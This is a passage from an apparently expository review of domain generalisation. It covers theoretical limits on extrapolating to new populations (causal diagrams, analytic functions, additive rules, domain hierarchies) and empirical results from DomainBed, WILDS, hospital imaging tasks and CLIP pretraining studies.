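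Suppose first that exposure and disease have no hidden common cause. Exposed patients are then healthy in 4.75/23, or 20.7%, of cases at the new hospital too, and unexposed patients are ill in 4.75/77, or 6.2%, of cases. The error is

0.86 × 20.7% + 0.14 × 6.2% = 18.6%.

The team can calculate this without any records from the new hospital. The target's error is higher than the error at either source, so by the mixture identity the target lies outside the hull.

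Suppose the diagram allows a hidden factor, such as occupation, that affects both exposure and disease. The first hospital's records are then compatible with exposure having no effect, with 23% of people falling ill and 77% staying healthy either way. At the first hospital, the hidden factor exposed mainly people who would fall ill anyway. At the new hospital, it might expose all of the healthy 77%, plus 9% who are ill, and leave the remaining 14%, all ill, unexposed. The model is then wrong for 77% + 14% = 91% of patients. The second hospital's records don't rule this out, because disease may arise differently there.

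We can find the exact maximum by sorting people into four types according to how they would respond to exposure: always ill, never ill, ill only if exposed, and ill only if not exposed. The unknowns are the shares of people with each combination of type and exposure. The first hospital's records and the shared mechanisms put linear constraints on these shares, so the largest error is the optimal value of a linear program. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the corresponding maximum is a tight bound for any diagram with discrete variables.

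Here the maximum error is 95.75%. At least 18.25% of people would fall ill if exposed, because the first hospital observed that share to be both exposed and ill, so at most 81.75% can be both exposed and healthy. Since 86% of patients at the new hospital are exposed, the model is right for at least 4.25%. The error can reach this maximum if some people fall ill only when not exposed.

The paper reports a worst case of 0.18 for this model, close to the answer without a hidden cause, although its own linear program allows the 91% case. The 0.18 comes from a search that trains neural networks to increase the target error. A search that stops short of the maximum returns too low a number, so its result is not a guarantee.

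Causal knowledge can also be used to identify good features that are not causes of the label. In another of the paper's examples, a rule based on the label's direct causes has 20% error everywhere. A different feature copies the label 90% of the time and otherwise copies an unstable variable. Because this mechanism does not change, predicting from that feature gives at most 10% error, even if the unstable variable is always wrong. A rule that combines the causes with the unstable variable has at most 4% error at the sources but can be wrong for every target patient.

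In the diagram for the coloured digits, only the mechanism for colour can change. The search found target errors of about 95% for pooled training, 90% for worst-source training and 65% for invariant risk minimisation. Jalaldoust and colleagues then use the search for training, by repeatedly generating data from the worst target found so far and retraining on all the data generated. The first two targets had opposite links between colour and label, so the next classifier relied on the digit's shape and had a worst-case error of about 25%, the lowest possible.

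That success depends on knowing in advance that colour is unstable. The other methods did not have this information, as the paper acknowledges, and a team that has it could just remove the colour. Diagrams are more useful when several mechanisms interact, as in the exposure example. However, source data cannot confirm that a mechanism is unchanged in the target population. If the new hospital also adopts different diagnostic criteria, the calculated limit no longer applies. A diagram that allows every mechanism to change gives no useful limit.

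### Smooth and analytic rules

The third kind of knowledge is about the rule itself. If the true rule is known to be quadratic, a quadratic that fits it exactly on one interval is correct everywhere, as in the earlier example with y = x². That assumption is very restrictive, so we next consider how much a weaker assumption can guarantee.

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, study analytic functions, which a convergent power series describes around every point. Analytic functions can extend to complex numbers, and the region of that extension determines how far extrapolation works. With one input and training data on [−1, 1], the relevant regions are ellipses in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1. Let ρ be the sum of an ellipse's two half-axes. If the function is analytic inside the ellipse, polynomials fitted to exact training data can approximate it on any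 interval [−ω, ω] with

ω + √(ω² − 1) < ρ,

which means up to the tips of the ellipse.

For example, 1/(1 + x²) is smooth for every real x, but it becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers i and −i. The largest ellipse that avoids them has half-axes √2 and 1, so polynomial extrapolation works only up to about x = 1.41.

The same calculation applies to a risk curve. Suppose the probability of illness is a logistic function centred at 0. With a slope of 1, the reach is 3.3, and with a slope of 10 it is only 1.05, so polynomials allow hardly any extrapolation when the risk changes steeply. A team that knows the curve is logistic could fit it directly and extrapolate much further, but this requires a stronger assumption.

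In practice, noise in the training data limits how far a polynomial can extrapolate. Let ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1). For polynomials of degree n, the approximation error shrinks roughly like (ζ/ρ)ⁿ, while the effect of noise can grow like ζⁿ. For example, extending 1/(1 + x²) from x = 1 to ω = 1.25 gives ζ = 2 and ρ ≈ 2.41. Reducing the approximation error tenfold then requires raising the degree by about 12, which multiplies the possible effect of noise by about 4,800.

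The main theorem of Adcock and colleagues covers functions with many inputs, or even infinitely many. Each input i has a number bᵢ that is larger when the function is less smooth in that input, and ε is an overall smoothness budget. Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and target inputs may have any distribution within the limits −ωᵢ and ωᵢ. The main condition is

Σᵢ bᵢ·(ζᵢ^(2/p − 1) − 1) < ε,

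where ζᵢ is calculated from ωᵢ and p is a number between 0 and 1. The bᵢ must also decay quickly enough. With m exact training records, the largest error on the target is then of order m^(1 − 1/p), apart from logarithms.

For p = ½, the error shrinks like 1/m. Extending the range of every input by 5% requires the sum of the bᵢ to be below 0.64·ε, and extending it by 25% requires the sum to be below 0.14·ε. If the function depends very smoothly on the later inputs, the limits for those inputs can grow without bound.

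This bound, unlike those based on Wasserstein distance, doesn't depend on how far the target distribution is from the source. The target error tends to zero as exact data accumulate, even if every target input lies outside the training range. Adcock and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained networks to predict the weight of aircraft wings and the solutions of fluid-flow equations, although the target error fell more slowly than the source error.

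The theorem suits computer simulations better than patient records. Its noise term is the square root of the summed squared errors in the training data, divided by log²(m), where m is the number of training records. If every record has an error of size s, this term is s·√m/log²(m), or about 1.2·s for 10,000 records and 29·s for 100 million. With noisy records, the guarantee eventually gets worse as more data are added. The theorem covers specially constructed polynomial and network classes but excludes yes-or-no rules, which jump at a threshold.

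### Additive and compositional rules

Some structures allow extrapolation to new combinations of familiar features without any smoothness. Suppose the expected outcome is a sum of one contribution per feature, f(x₁, x₂) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂). Average blood pressure might be 120 for younger non-smokers, 126 for younger smokers and 135 for older non-smokers. For older smokers, whom no source includes, the additive rule gives

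126 + 135 − 120 = 141.

The source populations must share enough feature values to separate each feature's contribution. If they include only younger non-smokers and older smokers, any split of the difference between age and smoking fits equally well, and the predictions for younger smokers and older non-smokers remain undetermined. Well-chosen combinations can determine an additive rule even when they are a tiny fraction of the total. Ten features with ten values each have ten billion combinations, but an additive rule has only 91 free parameters.

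The assumption fails when features interact. If smoking adds 15 points in older people instead of 6, the prediction of 141 is 9 points too low, and no amount of data from the other three groups would reveal the error. The same problem arises with yes-or-no labels. Suppose the label is 0 when neither of two features is present and 1 when exactly one is. The rules "at least one" and "exactly one" both fit these cases but predict opposite labels when both features are present.

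A compositional rule applies several steps in sequence, each to the result of the one before. A model that learns each step separately can handle sequences that never occurred in training. If each step errs with probability at most ε on the inputs that reach it, then by the union bound a chain of L steps is wrong with probability at most L·ε. With ε = 1%, this bound is 10% for ten steps and 100%, which is vacuous, for a hundred. The condition on the inputs is hard to meet, because a new sequence may give a step inputs that it never received in training.

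### Domain hierarchies

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, from July 2026, studies how much of a domain a learner must see before the rest is determined, without using probabilities. There are infinitely many possible inputs, which become available in a fixed order of finite stages, such as short strings before long ones. At each stage the learner sees the correct label of every input so far. It succeeds if it identifies the rule for all inputs, including those it has not seen.

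For a given order, what a learner can identify and when depends on the number of candidate rules in H. If H is finite, there is a stage by which the learner can identify any rule in it. If H is infinite but its rules can be listed, the learner can still identify each one eventually by always choosing the first rule in the list that fits the observations so far. But no single stage is late enough for all the rules, and there may be no stage at which the learner's choice is certain to be final.

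A guarantee that holds for every order is almost never possible. Theorem 12 states that for any class of more than two rules and any number M, there is a split of the inputs into M training inputs and the rest for which every learner fails on some rule. The proof is short:

1. Take three different rules from the class. Labels are "yes" or "no", so on each input at least two of the three agree.
2. There are infinitely many inputs and only three pairs of rules, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs.
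3. Use M of those inputs for training. The learner sees the same labels whichever rule of the pair is true, and its answer can match at most one of them.

For example, let the inputs be the positive whole numbers and let the rules be "yes from 1", "yes from 2" and "yes from 3". A training set of the million numbers from 3 upwards is consistent with all three rules, while the labels of 1 and 2 are enough to identify the true one. The theorem therefore shows that neither a tiny class of rules nor a huge training set is enough by itself. It does not show that learning fails for a typical split, or for the one a team actually faces.

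The problem remains even if a small error is allowed. If every input has nonzero probability at the target and H has more than two rules, there is an error level such that, for any number of stages, a suitable order keeps the learner's error above that level for that many stages. The level may be tiny, and in the example it depends on how often the numbers 1 and 2 occur. For a fixed order, any learner that fits all the labels so far has a target error no larger than the probability of the inputs still to come.

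Useful guarantees combine a particular order with a limit on the rule's complexity. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and stores only which of q states it is in. The paper cites a result that all strings of length up to 2q − 2 determine any rule such a machine can compute. For ten states and a two-symbol alphabet, the 524,286 strings of up to 18 symbols determine the rule for strings of any length.

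This guarantee requires the team to know q. The rule "no for strings of up to 18 symbols, yes for longer ones" needs 20 states and gives the same labels as "always no" on all of those training strings. For some richer kinds of rule, such as those given by linear context-free grammars, no computable formula gives a sufficient length. A bound on length also doesn't apply when inputs are ordered another way, such as by the number of reasoning steps.

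Teams that can correct their model after each stage may settle for making few mistakes. Suppose exactly one input in an infinite list has the label "yes". A learner that answers "no" until that input appears makes at most one mistake, whatever the order. But it can't identify the rule before then, and the input may appear later than any stage fixed in advance.

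## What happens on real held-out populations?

Researchers can test how well models generalise by holding out a population whose labels they have. They train on the other populations and measure the error on the held-out one.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran the best-known test of this kind. Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven image-classification tasks with three to six domains each. In one task the domains are photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and in another they are wildlife cameras at four locations. Each method goes through the same steps:

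1. Hide one domain and train on the others with 20 random choices of settings, such as the learning rate.
2. Keep one of the 20 models, using a selection rule fixed in advance.
3. Measure that model's accuracy on the hidden domain.
4. Repeat with each domain hidden in turn, and average the results.

The whole study ran three times and took 45,900 networks. Step 2 was the main novelty. Many earlier papers did not explain how they had chosen their settings, so they may have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three selection rules, each of which relies on a different assumption about the target:

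| Keep the model with the highest accuracy on | Assumption | Pooled training | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused images from the training domains | Target resembles the pooled sources | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain when it is left out in turn | Domains come from one pool | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Images from the hidden domain | None, but uses target labels | 68.9% | 69.4% |

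Source-risk minimisation ("pooled training" in the table) was within one point of the best method under every rule. The best methods, CORAL and MMD, both align feature distributions across the sources. Under the first rule, invariant risk minimisation scored 66.0% and worst-source training 65.5%. In the published version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz extended the comparison to fourteen algorithms and again found none that beat pooled training by more than one point.

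Pooled training also beat the best earlier published results on four of the tasks. On one of them it reached 77.4%, compared with 75.9% for the adversarial method of Albuquerque and colleagues. But it used a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. The comparison shows that these ordinary improvements helped more than the specialised methods did, but not whether adding the specialised methods would help further.

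On the coloured digits, accuracy depended on the rule used to select settings. Selecting by source accuracy gave about 52% for every method. Selecting with the hidden domain's labels raised invariant risk minimisation to 70.2% and pooled training to 58.5%. A model that used only shape would score 75% in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation can therefore get close to that score, but a team that selects by source accuracy will discard the model that does, because models that use colour score higher on the sources.

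Of the seven tasks in DomainBed, only the coloured digits task has a labelling rule that clearly changes between domains. The strong results for pooled training are therefore evidence about shifts that mostly change the inputs. They do not show that it would work well in a hospital with different diagnostic criteria.

The rotated digits are a useful test of the hull. Each domain contains digits turned by a single angle, and pooled training on the other five angles gave these errors:

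| Hidden angle | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.4% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 3.3% |

Mixing digits rotated by 15° with digits rotated by 45° does not produce digits rotated by 30°, so all six targets lie outside the convex hull of the training distributions. The error is still low, especially for targets with training angles on both sides. This is consistent with the bounds, which are loose or vacuous here, but it shows that total variation distance from the hull is a poor indicator of how hard these targets are.

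Matching the best methods is also different from doing well. Pooled training classified only 47.2% of images correctly at a hidden wildlife camera.

### Later re-evaluations

Large published gains have continued to shrink in fair comparisons. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a new run of IB-ERM, a method that compresses the features, on the wildlife cameras. IB-ERM's published accuracy was 56.4%, ten points above the DomainBed figure of 46.1% for pooled training. When the same researchers ran both methods, IB-ERM reached 50.3% and pooled training reached 49.0%.

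Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, applied the DomainBed approach to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 combinations of sources and target, and compared pooled training with eight specialised methods. These are average accuracies on hidden domains after training on several sources:

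| Task | Pooled training | Best specialised method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in three kitchens, video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Faults in motors under four operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment in videos | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

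Dong and colleagues call the gains over pooled training marginal, but their figures are more favourable. The method MOOSA, which trains the network on extra puzzles that relate the different kinds of input, had a higher average than pooled training in all ten of their multi-source comparisons, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. Another method, CMRF, was also ahead in all ten.

A team still could not have predicted the size of the gain or known which method to choose. The method that did best on kitchen actions with video and sound came last on motor faults, slightly below pooled training. In the motor tests, success on some operating conditions was also a poor guide to performance on another. Pooled training reached between 76% and 84% accuracy on three conditions but only 42% on the fourth. The task was not inherently harder there, since a network trained on the fourth condition reached 99.8%.

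### Starting from a large pretrained model

Large pretrained models have changed the comparison more than any new training objective has. A common choice is CLIP, which was trained to match hundreds of millions of web images with their captions. It can classify an image without further training by choosing the label whose text fits best.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, repeated five of the DomainBed tasks with a version of CLIP. They also split the test images according to how closely CLIP already matched each one with its correct label:

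| Model | All images | Good match | Poor match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Pooled training | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on all domains, including the target | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Pooled training made CLIP worse on new domains. CLIPood, which keeps the trained model close to the original, was 12.6 points better than pooled training. CORAL, which aligns the sources, reached only 65.0%. Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings and did not repeat DomainBed's search over 20 choices, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

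One possible explanation is that many networks fit the source records, and we can't tell from those records which will work on the target. The original CLIP model learned from other images, perhaps including some that resemble the target. Pooled training can overwrite what it learned from them without reducing source accuracy, and CLIPood is designed to preserve it.

The split between good and poor matches uses the correct labels, so it partly separates the images that CLIP already recognised from those it did not. Some of the poor matches are also hard images, since even the model trained on the target did worse on them. But CLIPood fell 18.7 points short of that model on poor matches and only 6.3 points short on good ones. The method therefore seems to help mainly on images that CLIP could already largely recognise after pretraining.

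More recent models leave less room for improvement on the older tasks. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tests a method that gives the classifier a description of each domain. On a task with photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the method's advantage over pooled training tended to shrink as the pretrained model grew. With one large CLIP model, the method averaged 98.6% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for DomainBed's pooled training on the same task in 2020.

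### Hospitals

WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, collects shifts that occur in practice. One of its tasks, Camelyon17, is to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. Researchers train a model on slides from three hospitals and test it on slides from another. The staining differs visibly between hospitals. A model trained on the pooled data classified 93.2% of new patches from the training hospitals correctly, but only 70.3% at the test hospital. Accuracy there was 59.5% with CORAL, which aligns features, and 64.2% with invariant risk minimisation.

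Under the total variation bound, error can rise by at most the distance between the two populations of labelled patches. It rose from 6.8% to 29.7%, so the test hospital's population must be at a distance of at least 0.229 from the pooled training population. A small rise would not have shown that the two populations were close.

Accuracy also varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random choices. The standard deviation was 6.4 points at the test hospital and 5.2 points at the training hospitals, so a single run would be an unreliable estimate of either accuracy.

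Consistent accuracy across hospitals would not by itself make a diagnostic system useful. Tsibulsky and colleagues point out that a system with 60% accuracy in every patient population would be stable but might have no practical use.

In 2018, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues identified a specific shortcut in networks that read chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on images from Indiana University's hospitals. The AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, was 0.931 on new images from the two training institutions and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

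Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient was therefore enough to give an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. A network could also identify which of the two institutions an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. So a model could do well on the combined data by recognising the hospital, which would not help it detect pneumonia in Indiana.

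The mixture identity applies to losses averaged over single patients, so it does not cover the AUC, which compares pairs of patients. The combined data contain many pairs with a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH, which a model can rank correctly by recognising the hospital. A model that recognises only the hospital has an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data but 0.5 at each hospital separately, even though both hospitals are inside the hull. A team that wants to use the hull guarantee should therefore calculate an error rate or another average loss at each source, and be wary of a pooled AUC.

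### Does web-scale training put more targets inside the hull?

A training set drawn from much of the public web includes photographs, sketches, medical images and many other kinds of data, so it may already include a domain that a benchmark treats as unseen. For this reason, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that CLIP needs harder tests. To measure the effect of this overlap directly, researchers have to remove a domain from the pretraining data and train the model again.

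*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) did this for renditions, such as drawings, paintings and clip art. An earlier study had removed close copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still did well on renditions. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images, about 11 million, were renditions.

The researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained a classifier on part of them to recognise renditions and natural images, and applied it to 200 million images. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images and tested them on cleaned versions of standard test sets:

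| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but hardly changed accuracy on natural images. The loss was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so collecting more natural images did not remove it. The true loss may be slightly larger, because about a million of the 57 million images may not have been natural. The researchers set the classifier so that 98% of the images it accepted as natural really were.

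The model trained on natural images had still learned something about renditions, since 17.8% accuracy is far above chance with hundreds of possible labels. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on more natural images needed fewer training renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

These results support the idea that web data bring more targets into or near the hull. But the error on those targets can still be high. The model trained with 13 million renditions was wrong on 59% of the test renditions. The hull guarantee only bounds the target error in terms of the source errors, and here one of those was high.

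If a domain makes up a share s of the pooled training data, its error is at most the pooled error divided by s. With 13 million renditions among 57 million images, s is 0.23, and the limit is 4.4 times the pooled error. If a kind of image makes up one in a thousand training images, a model could get every one of them wrong and add only 0.1 percentage points to its pooled error. Measuring each source's error separately would reveal this. Web data enlarge the hull, but they rarely come with domain labels, so the worst source in the hull is harder to check.

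### Which additions help?

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled the training mixture more closely. They trained smaller CLIP models on mostly natural images, added other styles in different combinations, and always tested on the same classes of sketches:

| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Natural images only | 19.5% |
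| Plus other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Plus other styles and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| Plus other styles and sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding paintings, clip art and other styles to the training data raised accuracy on sketches by more than ten points, even though the data still contained no sketches and the target stayed outside the hull. This supports the advice to collect diverse sources. However, models still failed on "quickdraw" images, which are very rough line drawings. Kempf and colleagues found that these share few features with the other styles.

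The third row is more surprising, because adding real sketches slightly lowered accuracy. The researchers suspected a shortcut. If all the training sketches show classes from one list, a model can learn that a sketch always belongs to that list, which is wrong for every test sketch. To check this, they used sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers in the test, and accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. Adding data that resemble the target's inputs can therefore lower accuracy when their labels are unrepresentative, and a distance between input distributions would not reveal this problem.

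Two studies from 2026 question whether common tests involve new populations. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) evaluates pretrained forecasting models on data from after every model's release, so the test data cannot have been in their training data. Models trained on series similar to the test series still had an advantage. In one of the five domains a simple classical method ranked first, and in another nothing beat repeating the value from the previous season. Later data may still come from much the same population as earlier data, as electricity demand might from one year to the next.

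*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) concerns language models whose training data contain reworded benchmark questions. It also discusses an objection to this line of research, that developers can bring all common tasks into the training data and need not care about performance outside it. The mixture identity gives some support to that strategy for tasks that the data cover, provided the model does well on them, but not for tasks that nobody thought to include.

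### Models trained on known mixtures of functions

With web data, nobody knows exactly what the training distribution contains. Researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial tasks. Each prompt contains several example inputs and outputs of a hidden function, followed by a new input. The model must infer the function from the examples and predict the output for the new input. This is called in-context learning.

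*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reports that transformers can be trained to learn linear functions, decision trees and small neural networks from examples in a prompt. They match or beat standard learning algorithms on these tasks. They could still learn this way when the test prompts differed somewhat from the training prompts, or when the final input differed somewhat from the examples in its prompt.

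*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023) describes transformers trained on mixtures of several classes of functions. When a test function came from a class that was well represented in training, the transformers did almost as well as if the class had been specified in advance. They did poorly on weighted averages of functions from different classes, and failed on functions unlike any in training.

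The failure on averages occurs outside the convex hull, where the mixture identity gives no guarantee, because a weighted average of functions is different from a mixture of populations. Suppose half the training prompts use the function y = x and the other half use y = −x. The average of the two functions is the flat line y = 0, but every prompt in any mixture of the two kinds shows a rising or falling line. The experiments are consistent with the theory, but the tasks are so much simpler than language that they offer only limited evidence about large language models.

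### Do the terms in the bounds predict the error?

A loose bound can still be useful if it ranks models or targets correctly, as the estimated distances did for product reviews. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021), Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested this on about 12,000 networks from three DomainBed tasks. They trained all the networks by minimising source risk, with 100 random choices of settings for each set of training domains. For each network, they estimated the source error, the divergence between source and target features, and the joint error λ, then compared the bound with the actual target error.

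The comparison uses a rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities put the networks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated:

| Bound | With λ | Without λ |
|---|---|---|
| H-divergence | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| HΔH-divergence, one source | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| HΔH-divergence, several sources | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The source error alone had a correlation of 0.71, higher than any of the bounds. A team without target labels can't calculate λ, so only the last column applies in practice. Adding the estimated divergence to the source error made the prediction much worse, presumably because the divergence varied between networks in ways unrelated to their target error.

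The divergence does contain some information. Source error and HΔH-divergence together reached 0.77 when Vedantam and colleagues chose the weights of the two terms separately for each combination of training and test domains. But choosing those weights requires the target errors of many networks, which a team with a new population does not have.

The bounds were loose mainly because the divergence was large, while λ was usually small. A single classifier using these features could therefore do well on both source and target, but the same features also made the two populations easy to tell apart. For example, suppose the label of each point in a plane depends only on its height, with the source on the left and the target on the right. A vertical line separates the populations perfectly, which makes the divergence as large as possible, but a horizontal line learned from the source still classifies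 the target correctly.

Such a bound is likely to be vacuous whenever the source and target populations look different. If a classifier can tell source from target with an error rate of e, the estimated discrepancy is 1 − 2e, so the bound reaches 100% once the source error and λ add up to 2e. For photographs and sketches, e might be 2%, so a source error of 3% and a λ of 1% would be enough. For two hospitals with different scanners, e could be even smaller.

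The best single predictor of target error in the study was the network's uncertainty about the target images, measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities. The correlation was 0.73, slightly higher than for source error. Entropy helped most with the rotated digits, where networks trained on angles from 30° to 75° were less confident and made more errors on upright digits than on digits turned by 15°. On the other two tasks, source error was the better predictor. Measuring entropy requires unlabelled target images, and no bound explains why it predicts error. It would also fail at the hospital that reverses every diagnosis, because the images and the model's confidence would be unchanged.

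### Does higher source accuracy mean higher target accuracy?

The correlation of 0.71 is part of a wider pattern. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on pairs of familiar and new test sets. On several pairs, the models lay close to a straight line when accuracy on the new set was plotted against accuracy on the familiar one, so one could be predicted from the other. The line differs between kinds of training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP models trained only on natural images do worse on renditions, such as drawings, than models trained on a random web sample that have the same accuracy on ordinary photographs.

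Where such a line exists, it helps explain why pooled training does so well in DomainBed, because anything that improves accuracy on the sources, such as a larger network, tends to improve accuracy on the target too. The classical bounds do not predict a line. They allow two models with the same source error to have very different target errors, and this happens on some data. Miller and colleagues found only a weak relationship on Camelyon17, the hospital task. The relationship is reversed in the shape and colour example, where the colour rule is better on the sources but far worse on the target.

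A team therefore has to test at least a few models on labelled data from its own target to confirm that a line exists there before relying on it. Results from a different unseen population may not be a good substitute. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compares language models' accuracies on several unseen test sets for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The correlations between test sets followed no consistent pattern across two families of models, so success on one unseen test set did not reliably predict success on another.
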